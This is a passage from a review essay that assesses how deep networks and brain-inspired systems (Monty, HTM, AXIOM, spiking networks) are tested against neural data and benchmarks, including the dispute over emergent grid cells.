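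Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, found that newer, more accurate networks predicted neurons less well on three sets of IT recordings from Brain-Score, reversing the earlier link between accuracy and neural prediction. They then tested 135 networks on recordings that showed which parts of an image drove each neuron. The IT neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces, whereas the best-fitting units of highly accurate networks often responded to the background. These recordings used only 14 images per monkey and came from patches of cortex chosen for their response to faces, so they are a narrow sample of IT.

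Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, put the turning point at about 70% accuracy on ImageNet, where the best networks explained around half of the neural variance. They also tested hundreds of networks from a public library on a relabelled version of ImageNet for which human accuracy is known; 111 fell within the human range and four were more accurate than people. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Among the less accurate networks, higher accuracy and larger training sets were associated with a better fit to IT, but none of the design choices they examined was associated with a better fit among the more accurate ones.

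The networks in these comparisons differ in architecture, training data and training method all at once. Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, separated these factors by training over 600 networks under controlled conditions, varying the network's size and the number of images. They fitted a curve to the average neural score across V1, V2, V4 and IT:

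S = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

C is the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations. As C grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score levels off at 0.48, where 1 is the noise ceiling. For agreement with primates' pattern of mistakes in recognising objects, the curve was 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06), which approaches a perfect score. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that more scaling might be enough to match behaviour but not the visual system. With an exponent of 0.06, though, halving the remaining gap in behaviour takes about 100,000 times as much computation.

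Their networks also show how much of the score comes from something other than training on the task. Before any training, two families of convolutional network already fitted the neural data well. A recurrent network modelled on the visual cortex did better than the others when training images were scarce, but with more images the architectures performed similarly. Training on pictures of handwritten digits barely changed the scores.

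Linsley's group finds a decline in neural fit where Gokce and Schrimpf find a plateau, partly because they draw the trend differently. Gokce and Schrimpf use a formula that can only rise and flatten, so it could not have represented a decline. Linsley's group emphasises the Pareto front, the set of networks that no other network beats on both accuracy and neural fit. This front slopes downward by definition, because any network beaten on both measures is excluded. The 2025 paper also describes the correlation between accuracy and neural fit as turning negative, which is better evidence for a real decline.

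*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026), the largest comparison so far, tested over 600 networks on eight datasets, including electrode recordings from macaques and fMRI, MEG and EEG (electrical recording from the scalp) in people. Networks that were more accurate at their training task fitted the brain better on average, but the gains became very small among the most accurate, which supports the view that brain fit plateaus. Well-known networks with very different sizes and training data had similar scores. The curves that Gokce and colleagues fitted also held for off-the-shelf networks they had left out of the fitting.

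The largest gains came from using more recordings to fit the mapping. Extrapolating from their data, the researchers estimated that scores on four of the eight datasets could eventually reach the noise ceiling with enough recordings and no change to the network. The plateau is therefore partly due to a shortage of data for fitting the mapping. This also makes it harder to conclude that better classifiers have become worse models of the brain, since the test may be too weak to detect an improvement.

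Testing networks on object recognition is now most useful for eliminating poor ones. Among the weak networks of 2014, accuracy was a good guide to which were closer to the brain, but it tells a modeller little about which of two good classifiers is closer. Some loss of correlation is to be expected in any group of accurate networks, because their accuracies differ less. Linsley's group offers a more specific reason: very accurate networks have learned to use features that people don't, such as background textures and watermarks. In an online game called ClickMe, they had people mark the parts of photographs most useful for recognising the object. Moderately accurate networks relied on the same parts, but agreement dropped sharply as accuracy rose further.

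### A network trained on children's video

Animals are also unlikely to learn from millions of labelled photographs. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), with Yamins as senior author, used 868 hours of video from cameras worn by 34 children aged five months to five years. The video adds up to about three months of one child's waking life.

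The network receives one frame of video and 10% of the patches of a second frame, 150 to 450 milliseconds away, and learns to fill in the rest. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the few patches from the second mainly show what moved. Training uses no labels and no named task.

After training, Aw and colleagues get the network to do tasks by changing its input slightly and comparing the results. To find the outline of a cup, they move one small patch of the cup, let the network predict the rest of the scene, and count whatever moves with the patch as part of the cup. They call this method zero-shot because the network never sees examples of the task. Given a pair of images like those from two eyes, the network judged which of two points was farther away with over 90% accuracy. It outlined objects about as well as several networks trained on human-drawn outlines, though not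 as well as the best one. It scored close to 100% on most parts of a new test of what happens when a hand pushes, lifts or separates objects. A version trained on 132 hours of video from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it saw the clips only once and in order of the child's age.

As a control, Aw and colleagues trained another version with the same total amount of visible picture, spread evenly over both frames. The two versions performed similarly when tested with a simple method that matches similar patches across frames. With the method that changes the input, the second version did drastically worse, because its few visible patches no longer represented motion alone. A measure based only on which patches the networks represent similarly would have missed this difference.

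Aw and colleagues also compared their network with human fMRI data and macaque electrode recordings. The fit to V1 approached its noise ceiling early in training, and the fit to later areas improved more slowly. Early layers matched early areas, and deeper layers matched later ones. When they trained networks on children's video instead of the usual data, neural predictivity in the higher visual areas fell by 2.1% for the smaller version of their network, 1.5% for the larger version, and 10.4% for V-JEPA2, a video network from Meta that also learns without labels.

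The developmental evidence is much weaker than the title suggests. The network reached 80% of its eventual gain in judging depth after 4.6% of its training, in physical reasoning after 8.7%, in tracking motion after 17.4% and in outlining objects after 69.8%. Aw and colleagues warn that this order partly reflects how hard each benchmark is, and nobody has given matched tests to children. The neural tests are also incomplete because they used the network's responses to still images, whereas its abilities come from procedures that Aw and colleagues wrote to move patches and compare predictions. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution may have built similar procedures into the brain, but testing this would require brain recordings made with moving scenes.

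### The dispute over grid cells

Vision researchers often asked only whether a network predicts neural recordings. Navigation researchers made a bolder claim, that training a network on a task would reproduce a strange pattern of activity biologists had already found in the brain.

Place cells, in the hippocampus, fire when an animal is at one or a few particular locations. Grid cells, in the nearby medial entorhinal cortex, fire at many locations, which form a triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells are grouped into modules, and those in one module share a spacing and orientation but have lattices shifted relative to each other. The spacing grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

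Most researchers think grid cells help with path integration, the ability to keep track of position by adding up one's own movements. Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, explain why it would help for each cell to fire at a lattice of locations. With one place cell per location, updating is easy, because the active cell and a step north determine which cell should fire next, but the brain would need a cell for every location. If each cell fired at several scattered places, combinations of cells could identify far more locations, but the same cell and the same step could lead to different cells depending on where the animal was. In a grid module, the lattices are shifted copies of one another, so a step north from any place where a given cell fires leads to the same next cell. Several modules together identify the location.

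In 2018, two groups reported that networks develop this code on their own. Andrea Banino and colleagues wrote in *Nature* that grid-like representations "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to track position in two-dimensional arenas from velocity signals. Their networks developed grid-like units, units that respond near borders and units that respond in bands, all of which exist in the entorhinal cortex. The order in which grid-like and border units appeared also agreed with studies of developing animals. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2019), in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells*, gave a mathematical account of why the pattern appears, and later stressed that the lattices are hexagonal when units, like neurons, can't fire at negative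 rates.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the learning settings and the form in which the network had to report its position. Most learned to estimate position to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres square. Few developed anything like grid cells, even though the researchers searched mostly near settings that had worked in earlier papers and counted a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit passed the threshold.

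The form of the output made most of the difference.

| What the network had to report | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Position as two ordinary coordinates | No |
| Position in polar coordinates | No |
| Activity of artificial place cells, each with one smooth bump (Gaussian) | Almost never |
| Activity of artificial place cells whose bump has a ring of inhibition around it (difference of Gaussians) | Rarely |
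| A particular version of the same shape (difference of softmaxes) | Yes, for a suitable bump width |

The ring of inhibition matters because it makes the target activity vary most strongly at one spatial scale. Units that capture the target efficiently must then vary at that scale too. When firing rates can't be negative, the best solution combines three sets of waves of that wavelength, at 60 degrees to one another, which add up to a hexagonal lattice. The modeller therefore sets the spacing of the lattice by choosing the width of the bump. Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed this by varying the width. The networks nearly always developed one module where animals have several, so they could not predict the ratio between the modules' spacings. Ila Fiete, the senior author, said in the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022) that relaxing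 any of the specific requirements on the output strongly reduces a network's ability to produce grid cells, though the network usually still solves the task.

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022), in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, replied that none of this contradicted their theory, because hexagonal grid cells appear robustly when the theory predicts them and are absent when it predicts they will be. This is a fair reply to the charge that the results are fragile, since a theory that states its conditions isn't refuted by a failure outside them. It is weaker against the charge that path integration doesn't explain grid cells, because the conditions concern the network's output.

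Schaeffer and colleagues centred their response, *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023), on that second charge. They pointed out that Sorscher's group had itself obtained grid-like units from simple networks that received no velocity signal and so could not path-integrate. They also disputed the claim of robustness. The difference-of-Gaussians networks only occasionally developed lattices within the range where the theory predicts them, and Schaeffer's group could not reproduce one successful run from two other random starting points. Sorscher's group had published new code that produced square lattices from smooth place cells, but the lattices disappeared when Schaeffer's group reduced the dropout, a training method that randomly silences units.

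*Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) also tested two of the theory's assumptions about real place cells, including the ring of inhibition, against recordings and found that neither is likely to be true. This neural test examined what the whole simulation depended on, and it needed far fewer networks than the large sweep.

In their review, Dorrell and Whittington consider the unrealistic place cells a much more serious problem than the need for precise settings, since a brain could simply use those settings. But they find that path integration contributes something. Models that only need to encode position efficiently produce lattices in two orientations 30 degrees apart, which animals don't show, while networks that also path-integrate produce aligned lattices. According to the review, several modules appear when a model has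 to path-integrate, encode position precisely enough for a nonlinear decoder to read, and keep its firing rates low and non-negative. This fits the contravariance principle.

The best evidence that grid cells serve path integration came from animals. In mice, removing one type of glutamate receptor from the region around the hippocampus disrupted grid cells and impaired path integration but left other spatial cells intact. Another study estimated connections between entorhinal neurons from the timing of their pulses and found the shifted pattern that hand-built circuit models of path integration had predicted. Grid cells therefore probably do serve path integration, as the task-trained networks suggested, but the grid-like units in those networks were poor evidence for it. Most networks that path-integrate lack such units, and some that don't path-integrate have them.

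In comments that eLife published with *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, a reviewer distinguished two ways to use a network trained on a task. If the biological constraints are known, training the network on a candidate function and finding grid cells supports the idea that grid cells serve that function. If the function is known, training can show which biological constraints are needed to produce grid cells. Critics objected that Sorscher's group and others tried to do both at once. Someone who adjusts the constraints until grid cells appear can no longer count their appearance as support for the function.

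The dispute also reached the neural test. In 2021, Aran Nayebi and colleagues used path-integrating networks to predict recordings from mouse entorhinal cortex accurately, and concluded that they were excellent models of it. In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher and colleagues likewise report that trained networks fit neurons significantly better than hand-designed models do. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the trained networks win because their activity varies in more independent directions, which gives the regression more to work with. They measured this with effective dimensionality:

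D = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the activity along one direction. If ten directions have equal variance, D is 10, and if one direction has nearly all of it, D is close to 1. Neural predictivity rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of D, and other groups found the same relation for macaque IT and for human auditory cortex. A modeller should therefore compare a network with a control model of similar dimensionality before attributing the fit to the task. The good fits aren't necessarily spurious, because brain activity may also vary in many directions and a good model would need to match that.

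### Tuning a trained network on brain data

Brain-tuning takes a network already trained on a task and trains it further on brain recordings. Yamins and colleagues used an early related approach when they searched for networks that fit neural data.

In 2026, Gokce and colleagues measured the trade-off between neural fit and task accuracy by training networks on alternating batches, some for predicting brain responses and others for classifying ImageNet photographs. For a small vision transformer, the average neural score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, and ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. Four other networks also gained in neural fit and lost accuracy. The improvement in neural fit usually carried over to recordings not used in training, including some made with other methods, so the networks had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. The gains kept growing with the amount of neural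 data, and they were larger when the recordings came from later visual areas.

However, an increase of 0.006 closes only about 1% of the distance to the noise ceiling. Gokce and colleagues got a larger increase, from 0.516 to 0.527, by keeping the same network and using a mapping that shares most of its weights across subjects. Improving the mapping is easier for anyone who mainly wants accurate predictions, but when the goal is to tell models apart, it carries the risk that Avitan and Golan found in flexible mappings.

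Toneva instead wants to use brain-tuned models to form new hypotheses about speech. Her group had found that language models trained only on text could predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Words with more letters usually have more speech sounds, and when the group removed information about word length, the models could no longer predict this activity. She reports that language models tuned on brain recordings of people listening to natural speech predict activity in new people hearing new stories, and that they use features of speech beyond word length. Researchers could then study those features by examining the tuned model. She notes that tuning a large model takes more brain data than a single study usually provides.

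Linsley's group tuned networks on human behaviour. Their method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes a network during ImageNet training when its decisions depend on parts of a picture other than those people marked in the ClickMe dataset. They trained six networks this way, using markings for 200,000 images. The harmonized networks predicted IT neurons significantly better than any of the 135 others, and Linsley and colleagues say the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. Because the training used no neural data, this improvement is stronger evidence of similarity to the brain than one produced by brain-tuning.

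The harmonizer result suggests a way to interpret the accuracy loss that Gokce and colleagues found. Fitting recordings may use capacity the network needs for the task, or it may make the network rely less on backgrounds and watermarks that help on ImageNet but that brains don't use. Testing on photographs of objects against misleading backgrounds could separate these explanations, which accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs can't do. If the second is right, the tuned network should lose accuracy on the ordinary photographs and gain it on the misleading ones.

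## Brain theories tried on object recognition, games and other practical tasks

Task-trained networks draw little on theories of how the brain works. Some researchers have instead written such a theory as a program and tried it on practical tasks. The longest-running attempt comes from Jeff Hawkins, who invented the Palm Pilot handheld computer and later ran Numenta, a company that studies the cortex to build intelligent machines.

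### Hawkins's theory and the missing benchmarks

Hawkins builds on the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's 1970s proposal that the neocortex consists of many copies of one circuit, the cortical column. Byrnes summarised the theory in *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years*. A human has about 150,000 columns, each covering a square millimetre of cortex and running through its full depth. Tissue from visual, motor and language areas looks much alike under the microscope, and people blind from birth use their visual cortex for other things. Byrnes noted that many but not all neuroscientists accept the idea, and he wondered how a uniform cortex could produce specific instincts, such as those for language.

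Hawkins also claims that a column receiving signals from a fingertip learns a map of a coffee cup, tracks the finger's position on it, and predicts what the finger will feel when it moves. He proposes that columns track position with cells like grid cells. In Byrnes's simplified version, a column has three rings of 9, 10 and 11 cells, with one cell active in each ring. Each step to the right moves the activity one cell along in every ring. The combined pattern repeats only after 9 × 10 × 11 steps, so 30 cells can represent 990 positions. Many columns work on the same object at once and vote on what it is, which gives the Thousand Brains Theory its name.

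Numenta's earlier software, Hierarchical Temporal Memory (HTM), implemented a different part of the theory, sequence learning. Most of a neuron's synapses lie too far from the cell body to make it fire. Hawkins argues that when 10 to 40 neighbouring synapses on a distant branch are active together, they prime the cell to fire slightly sooner and silence its neighbours when its main input arrives. A network of such cells responds differently to expected and unexpected events.

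Yann LeCun, then head of artificial intelligence research at Facebook, discussed HTM in a 2014 Reddit question session, excerpted in FastML's *Yann LeCun's answers from the Reddit AMA*. He thought Hawkins had the right intuitions, including the importance of predicting events over time, but had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to turn them into working systems. He knew of no serious task on which HTM had come close to the best methods. His advice on people who claim to have worked out how the brain works was, "Ask them what error rate they get on MNIST or ImageNet." MNIST is a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits.

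Users raised the same complaint on Numenta's forum. In the thread *Standard Benchmarks and Scientific Rigor*, one asked for results on vision and language. A Numenta representative replied that the company's software "doesn't do well on vision tasks", that Numenta had never claimed it did, and that it worked well on streams of numbers. In another thread, *Has anyone tested Numenta on well-known benchmarks?*, a user compared HTM and deep learning to a dump truck and a racing car, which use similar engines for different jobs. He pointed out that HTM can learn a transition from a single exposure, and asked how deep networks would do on HTM's problems.

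This is a reasonable defence of the software, because ImageNet photographs don't change over time and a program that learns sequences has little to learn from them. It is a weaker defence of the theory. Hawkins holds that the visual cortex runs the same algorithm as the rest of the neocortex, so if HTM captured that algorithm, it should eventually do well at vision. Its poor results on vision meant something important was missing or wrong.

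### A benchmark from the company that topped it

Numenta responded to the demand for evidence with its own test. Lavin and Ahmad (2015) introduced the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark in *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms*. It contains 58 files of readings over time, about 365,000 in all, including server activity, temperatures inside an industrial machine and the volume of social media chatter. People marked the anomalies by hand. A detector reads each file in order, without looking ahead, and raises an alarm when the readings depart from their earlier pattern.

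The benchmark places a time window around each anomaly. A detector earns up to one point for its first alarm inside the window, with earlier alarms earning more. It loses points if it raises no alarm inside the window or raises any outside it. In Lavin and Ahmad's example, one early detection and three false alarms give 0.69 points, because a false alarm counts about a ninth as much as a detection under the standard settings. Lavin and Ahmad then rescale the total so that a detector that never raises an alarm scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100.

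HTM predicts the next reading and rates how surprising the actual reading is. A second step compares recent surprise with the usual level for that stream, so that a naturally erratic stream doesn't set off constant alarms. This detector scored 64.7, compared with 47.1 for one from Twitter, 35.7 for Etsy's Skyline and 16.8 for random alarms. On the machine data, only HTM caught a subtle change that preceded a catastrophic failure.

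The random detector's score shows that the figures are somewhat inflated. Random alarms should score about zero under the standard settings, but the benchmark sets each detector's alarm threshold to maximise its score on the same data used for the reported results. All the detectors benefited from this, so it doesn't explain HTM's lead.

More of the lead comes from the second step, which is ordinary statistics and not based on the cortex. On a later scoreboard from Numenta, HTM scored 70.1 with this step and 53.6 without it. *No Free Lunch But A Cheaper Supper* (2019) reports the same figures. Another version of HTM, written in Java, scored 56.8. Engineering choices around the theory therefore changed the score by about as much as the gap between HTM and Twitter's detector in 2015. Numenta has since listed the ARTime detector at 74.9, above its own.

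Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, criticized the field's most popular datasets more broadly. They found that one line of basic code could solve most of Numenta's examples, and called such problems trivial. They also questioned the labels on Numenta's record of New York taxi demand, which mark five anomalies: the city's marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. They found Numenta's scoring function very hard to interpret and said almost nobody used it. They would rather put a single anomaly in each test file and report how often a detector finds it. *Anomaly Detection in Predictive Maintenance* (2021) adds that Numenta's scoring isn't clearly defined for every situation.

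The one-line argument is weaker against Numenta's ranking than against its individual files, because Wu and Keogh wrote or tuned their lines while looking at the data, whereas Numenta requires one threshold for all 58 files. They ran their systematic search on Yahoo's benchmark, where one-liners with settings chosen separately for each series solved 316 of 367. They say that a one-line solution doesn't prove that other methods are useless. But if most of the files are that easy, a high score is weak evidence that the detector is special. *Benchmarking Unsupervised Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) repeats these concerns and notes that Wu and Keogh's own replacement covers only one variable at a time.

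Even an undisputed win would be evidence almost entirely about the engineering. Statistical programs with no connection to the brain can also spot a failing server, so passing the test is little evidence that a theory of the cortex is right.

### How much worse, and a piece of the puzzle

A commenter under Byrnes's post on Hawkins wanted the whole approach tested on ordinary benchmarks. Byrnes had recommended the work of Numenta co-founder Dileep George, who later developed a different model of how the cortex remembers sequences. Byrnes said he would be surprised to find any benchmark on which George's model beat deep networks, and thought its strength was learning continuously as its surroundings change.

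In the same comment, Byrnes explained that he took some brain-like algorithms seriously for reasons other than their present usefulness. Human brains can do everything that humans do, including inventing new technology, so he reasoned that the brain's high-level algorithms must be able to do it too, once someone understands them well enough. One of those algorithms can therefore matter as part of the full system even if it isn't useful on its own.

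The commenter replied that the point of a benchmark is to learn how much worse a method is. His example was gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. He said a carefully tuned neural network almost always beats it on a certain kind of medium-sized problem. But if the gap is usually only 2–5%, he would happily use gradient boosting there instead, because it is faster, more stable and easier to tune.

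The commenter is right that the size of a gap matters and that a ranking leaves it out. A program that learns from one example may be worth having if it comes within 3% of the best network, but probably not if it trails by 40%. His example, though, compares two finished tools. For a theory of one part of the brain, the gap also reflects everything its makers haven't built yet. If unfinished models nearly always fail, a failure barely changes the chance that the theory is right.

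Byrnes's argument explains why a correct theory of one part of the brain can lose on a practical task. It doesn't help anyone decide whether a theory is correct, because a mistaken one would lose too. The argument applies equally to Hawkins's theory, George's and any number of mistaken ones, so supporters of a theory need other evidence. They can compare it with recordings from the part of the brain it describes, or name in advance a task for which the theory alone should be enough. For example, if George's model is good at learning in a changing environment, someone should measure how good it is there. The size of the performance gap would then be informative in the way the commenter wanted.

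### Monty and the household objects

Hawkins's group has since built a system and tested it on a task that suits the theory. *The Thousand Brains Project* (Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins, 2024) describes the design and names its first version Monty, after Mountcastle. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reports the first measurements of its performance.

Monty has sensor modules, learning modules and a motor system. A sensor module processes a small patch of a surface, 64 by 64 pixels with depth, and outputs the location of the patch's centre, the directions in which the surface faces and curves there, and features such as colour. A learning module represents a cortical column and stores these outputs as points on a three-dimensional map of the object. During training it receives the object's name and true orientation, so that it can align observations made from different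 sides.

To recognise an object, a learning module keeps a long list of hypotheses. Each one names an object, an orientation R and a location x on that object's map, and carries a score for the evidence in its favour. When the sensor moves by v, the module updates the location in every hypothesis:

new x = old x + R⁻¹v

R⁻¹ converts the sensor's movement into the object's coordinates. If the sensor moves sideways, the hypothesis that the mug is upright places the sensor further round the side, while the hypothesis that it is lying down may place the sensor nearer the rim. For each hypothesis, the module compares the sensor's reading with the map at the predicted location and raises or lowers the hypothesis's score. It stops when one hypothesis leads by a set margin, or after a maximum number of steps.

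Monty can also choose where to move its sensor. If the two leading candidates are a mug and a soup can, it lines up its maps of them and moves the sensor to the point on the mug farthest from any point on the can, which is on the handle. This raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cut the median number of steps from 30 to 28. The gains were small because the sensor already followed edges and curves efficiently.

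Voting lets several learning modules share their hypotheses. If one module's finger is on the rim of a mug, the module can use the distance between the fingers to calculate where a second finger should be on the same mug. Its vote supports the second module's hypothesis only if that hypothesis places the second finger at the calculated location. With more modules, Monty needed far fewer steps and its accuracy stayed about the same.

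Leadholm and colleagues tested Monty in a simulator on the YCB set, a collection of 77 common household objects. They trained it on 14 orientations of each object and then made the test progressively harder.

| Test condition | Objects recognised | Median error in orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar orientations, no noise | 98.6% | 0° |
| Noise in what the sensor reports | 95.1% | 3° |
| New orientations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
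| Noise and new orientations | 88.1% | 6° |
| Noise, new orientations and every surface the same blue | 73.1% | 7° |

The noise included random errors of about 2 millimetres in location. For symmetrical objects, Leadholm and colleagues measured the orientation error from the closest orientation that Monty couldn't tell apart from the others, which is fair for a plain bowl and makes the errors smaller. They take the result with blue surfaces as a sign that Monty relies on shape, as people do. But they built that preference into Monty, since a mismatch in shape can lower a hypothesis's score, unlike a mismatch in colour.

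They then compared Monty with vision transformers. A transformer that started from random weights learned much more slowly than Monty. After a single view of each object, Monty recognised about 50% of the objects and this transformer about 30% (guessing would give 1.3%). With eight views, Monty reached 88%, though its average error in orientation was 46 degrees. A transformer pre-trained on 14 million photographs named objects about as well as Monty but judged their orientation worse. When the models learned the objects one at a time, Monty forgot little, whereas the pre-trained transformer kept overwriting what it had learned.

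Monty also needed much less computation. Leadholm and colleagues estimate that training the pre-trained transformer took about 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as training Monty. Nearly all of those operations went into the 14 million photographs, which the transformer saw 90 times each. Anyone who downloads a pre-trained network needs to do only the later training on the household objects. That training used 25 passes through 1,078 images, which works out at about 11,000 times Monty's total. By the same arithmetic, the transformer that started from random weights used about 34,000 times as much. When recognising objects, Monty was more accurate for the same amount of computation. However, the computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of objects it knows, so recognising an object would take about 13 times as much computation with 1,000 known objects as with 77.

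Monty's makers chose the task, the conditions and the competing models, and some of those choices favoured Monty. Each object appeared alone in a simulator, and Monty received depth readings from which fixed code computed the geometry of the surface. The transformers also received depth, but had to learn to interpret it from a few pictures, without the altered copies of training images that engineers normally add. Leadholm and colleagues did restrict Monty too, by keeping its sensor in one place for most of these comparisons. Including standard remedies for forgetting, such as storing and replaying old examples, would have made the comparison more demanding, as would including another program that matches shapes in three dimensions. Leadholm and colleagues name a 2014 system for recognising objects in a robot's hand as the closest earlier work, but they didn't test it against Monty.

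The results show that a program built on Hawkins's principles can recognise real shapes from very little data, which HTM never did. They can't show how Monty compares with the best alternatives or whether the same design works for language, moving objects or cluttered rooms. Leadholm and colleagues say they don't claim that Monty is better than every other learning system.

Monty's results are even weaker evidence about the brain. Clay and colleagues say they left many components free of biological constraints, and Monty stores its maps as explicit points in ordinary three-dimensional coordinates. An engineer who had never heard of cortical columns could build something similar. Leadholm and colleagues compare Monty's list of hypotheses to a particle filter, a standard method robots use to work out where they are. Monty's success supports the claim, at Marr's computational level, that movement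 and object-centred maps are enough for this task, but it gives almost no support to the claim that every cortical column makes such maps.

Researchers could test that claim directly by recording from the part of an animal's cortex that serves one fingertip while the finger explores the same object in several orientations. Hawkins's theory predicts that some cells there will follow the finger's location on the object, even when the object turns and the hand has to move differently. Comparing Monty's mistakes with people's would also help.

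### Vicarious and the CAPTCHAs

After Numenta, George co-founded another company, Vicarious, which also aimed to build artificial intelligence from ideas about the cortex. In the 2014 question session, LeCun called Vicarious "mostly hype". He said that it had published nothing about its technology and that its only demonstration was far behind what ordinary convolutional networks could do.

In 2017, George and his colleagues at Vicarious described in *Science* a program that reads CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites used to tell people from software. The program represents the outline of a letter separately from the appearance of its surface. Neighbouring pieces of an outline constrain one another, as connections between nearby neurons in the visual cortex may allow, and signals also run from the letters back to the edges. These features let the program work out which edges belong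 to which letter when letters overlap. It solved about two thirds of the puzzles from Google's reCAPTCHA and more than half of those from Yahoo and PayPal, at a time when security researchers considered a CAPTCHA broken if software could solve 1% of them.

The program's main advantage was that it needed very little training data, only a few examples of each character. A convolutional network that the group trained for comparison solved more of the reCAPTCHA puzzles, about 90%, but needed over two million training images. The network was also fragile. Its accuracy fell below 40% when the group widened the gaps between letters by 15%, a change that people barely notice.

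The result answered LeCun's complaint about missing evidence, but mostly by showing that the program worked as engineering. If a network without George's cortical features can read the puzzles more accurately, reading them is poor evidence that the brain uses those features. The test with wider gaps is somewhat better evidence because it compares how systems fail. It counts against the convolutional network as a model of human reading, but other methods that represent outlines might have done just as well. George and his colleagues later proposed which layers of the cortex could carry out each step of their program, and neuroscientists can check that proposal against anatomy and recordings.

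### AXIOM and its ten games

Researchers at the company Verses AI, including the neuroscientist Karl Friston, described AXIOM in 2025. It draws on Friston's theory of active inference, which holds that brains predict what they will sense and act to keep surprise low. AXIOM divides each frame of a video game into objects, learns a small set of ways objects move, and learns which encounters between objects bring reward or punishment. It plans by predicting the results of its possible actions. When an event doesn't fit its model, it adds new parts to the model.

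The team let AXIOM play ten simple games for 10,000 steps each. They compared it with two strong deep reinforcement learning programs, which train a neural network by trial, error and reward. AXIOM matched or beat both on all ten games, with a much smaller model. Most such programs need far more practice, so this is a gain in learning speed.

However, the team wrote the games themselves, as Numenta wrote its benchmark. The games consist of simple coloured shapes on plain backgrounds, which suits AXIOM because it is built on the assumption that the world contains separate objects. The deep networks had to learn this from the pixels. A fairer test of active inference would give a conventional planner the same description of the objects and measure how much of AXIOM's lead remained.

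Even then, the result would be about a planning method, not the brain. AXIOM represents objects with standard statistical distributions, and nobody has matched its parts to cells or brain areas. It assumes that scenes contain separate objects, which resembles what psychologists have found in young infants, so it may be a useful idea about human learning. Testing that would mean comparing AXIOM's early mistakes with those of people new to the same games.

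### Handwritten digits and spiking networks

Researchers who build networks of spiking neurons adopted the MNIST digits that LeCun recommended and came to rely on them heavily. The large brain model Spaun also read handwritten digits. In 2015 Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook reported a well-known spiking network that reached 95% accuracy on MNIST without being given the right answers during training. Its learning rule, which biologists have observed in real synapses, strengthens the connection between two neurons when the first fires just before the second.

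High scores on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, are easy to get. A program that adds up weighted pixels reaches about 92%. In 2019 Bernd Illing, Wulfram Gerstner and Johanni Brea reviewed papers on biologically plausible learning, which typically counted about 98% as success. They then built a spiking network and trained only its output layer, leaving the hidden layer's connections at fixed random values. It scored above 98%. Such a score therefore can't show that a rule for training hidden layers works, let alone that the brain uses it.

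MNIST also can't be used to test the benefits of spikes, because still pictures have no timing. Some researchers tried to add timing by recording the digits with a moving camera that reports only changes in brightness. But Laxmi Iyer and colleagues found that networks that ignored the exact timing of the camera's signals did as well as spiking ones.

Defenders of MNIST can reply that it is quick and familiar, and that a network that can't read digits probably has something wrong with it. That makes it a good first check on a new program. It stops being useful near the top of the scale, where good and bad ideas score almost the same. In the same year as Illing and colleagues' paper, Mike Davies, who led Intel's work on brain-inspired chips, urged the field to agree on benchmarks better suited to its aims.

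NeuroBench, which a large group from universities and companies published in 2025, does much of what Davies asked for. Its tasks include learning new spoken words from a few examples without forgetting the old ones, finding objects in the output of cameras that record changes in brightness, and predicting a monkey's movements from recordings of its motor cortex. Alongside accuracy, NeuroBench measures how much memory a network needs, how many of its units and connections are inactive, and how many operations it performs. A separate set of tests measures speed and energy use on complete machines. The benchmark can therefore show how much less accurate a spiking network is than an ordinary one and whether it uses less memory, computation or energy in return, as the commenter demanded.

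NeuroBench is designed to test whether brain-inspired engineering is useful in practice, and it does this better than MNIST. Even its tasks that use recordings from monkeys don't test whether a model works like the brain. A network can learn to predict a monkey's hand movements from motor cortex recordings without working as the motor cortex does. The same recordings could be used to test this if researchers also checked whether activity inside the network resembles activity in the monkey's motor cortex, and whether that resemblance holds for movements that weren't in the training data.

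## Simulated nervous systems that control simulated bodies

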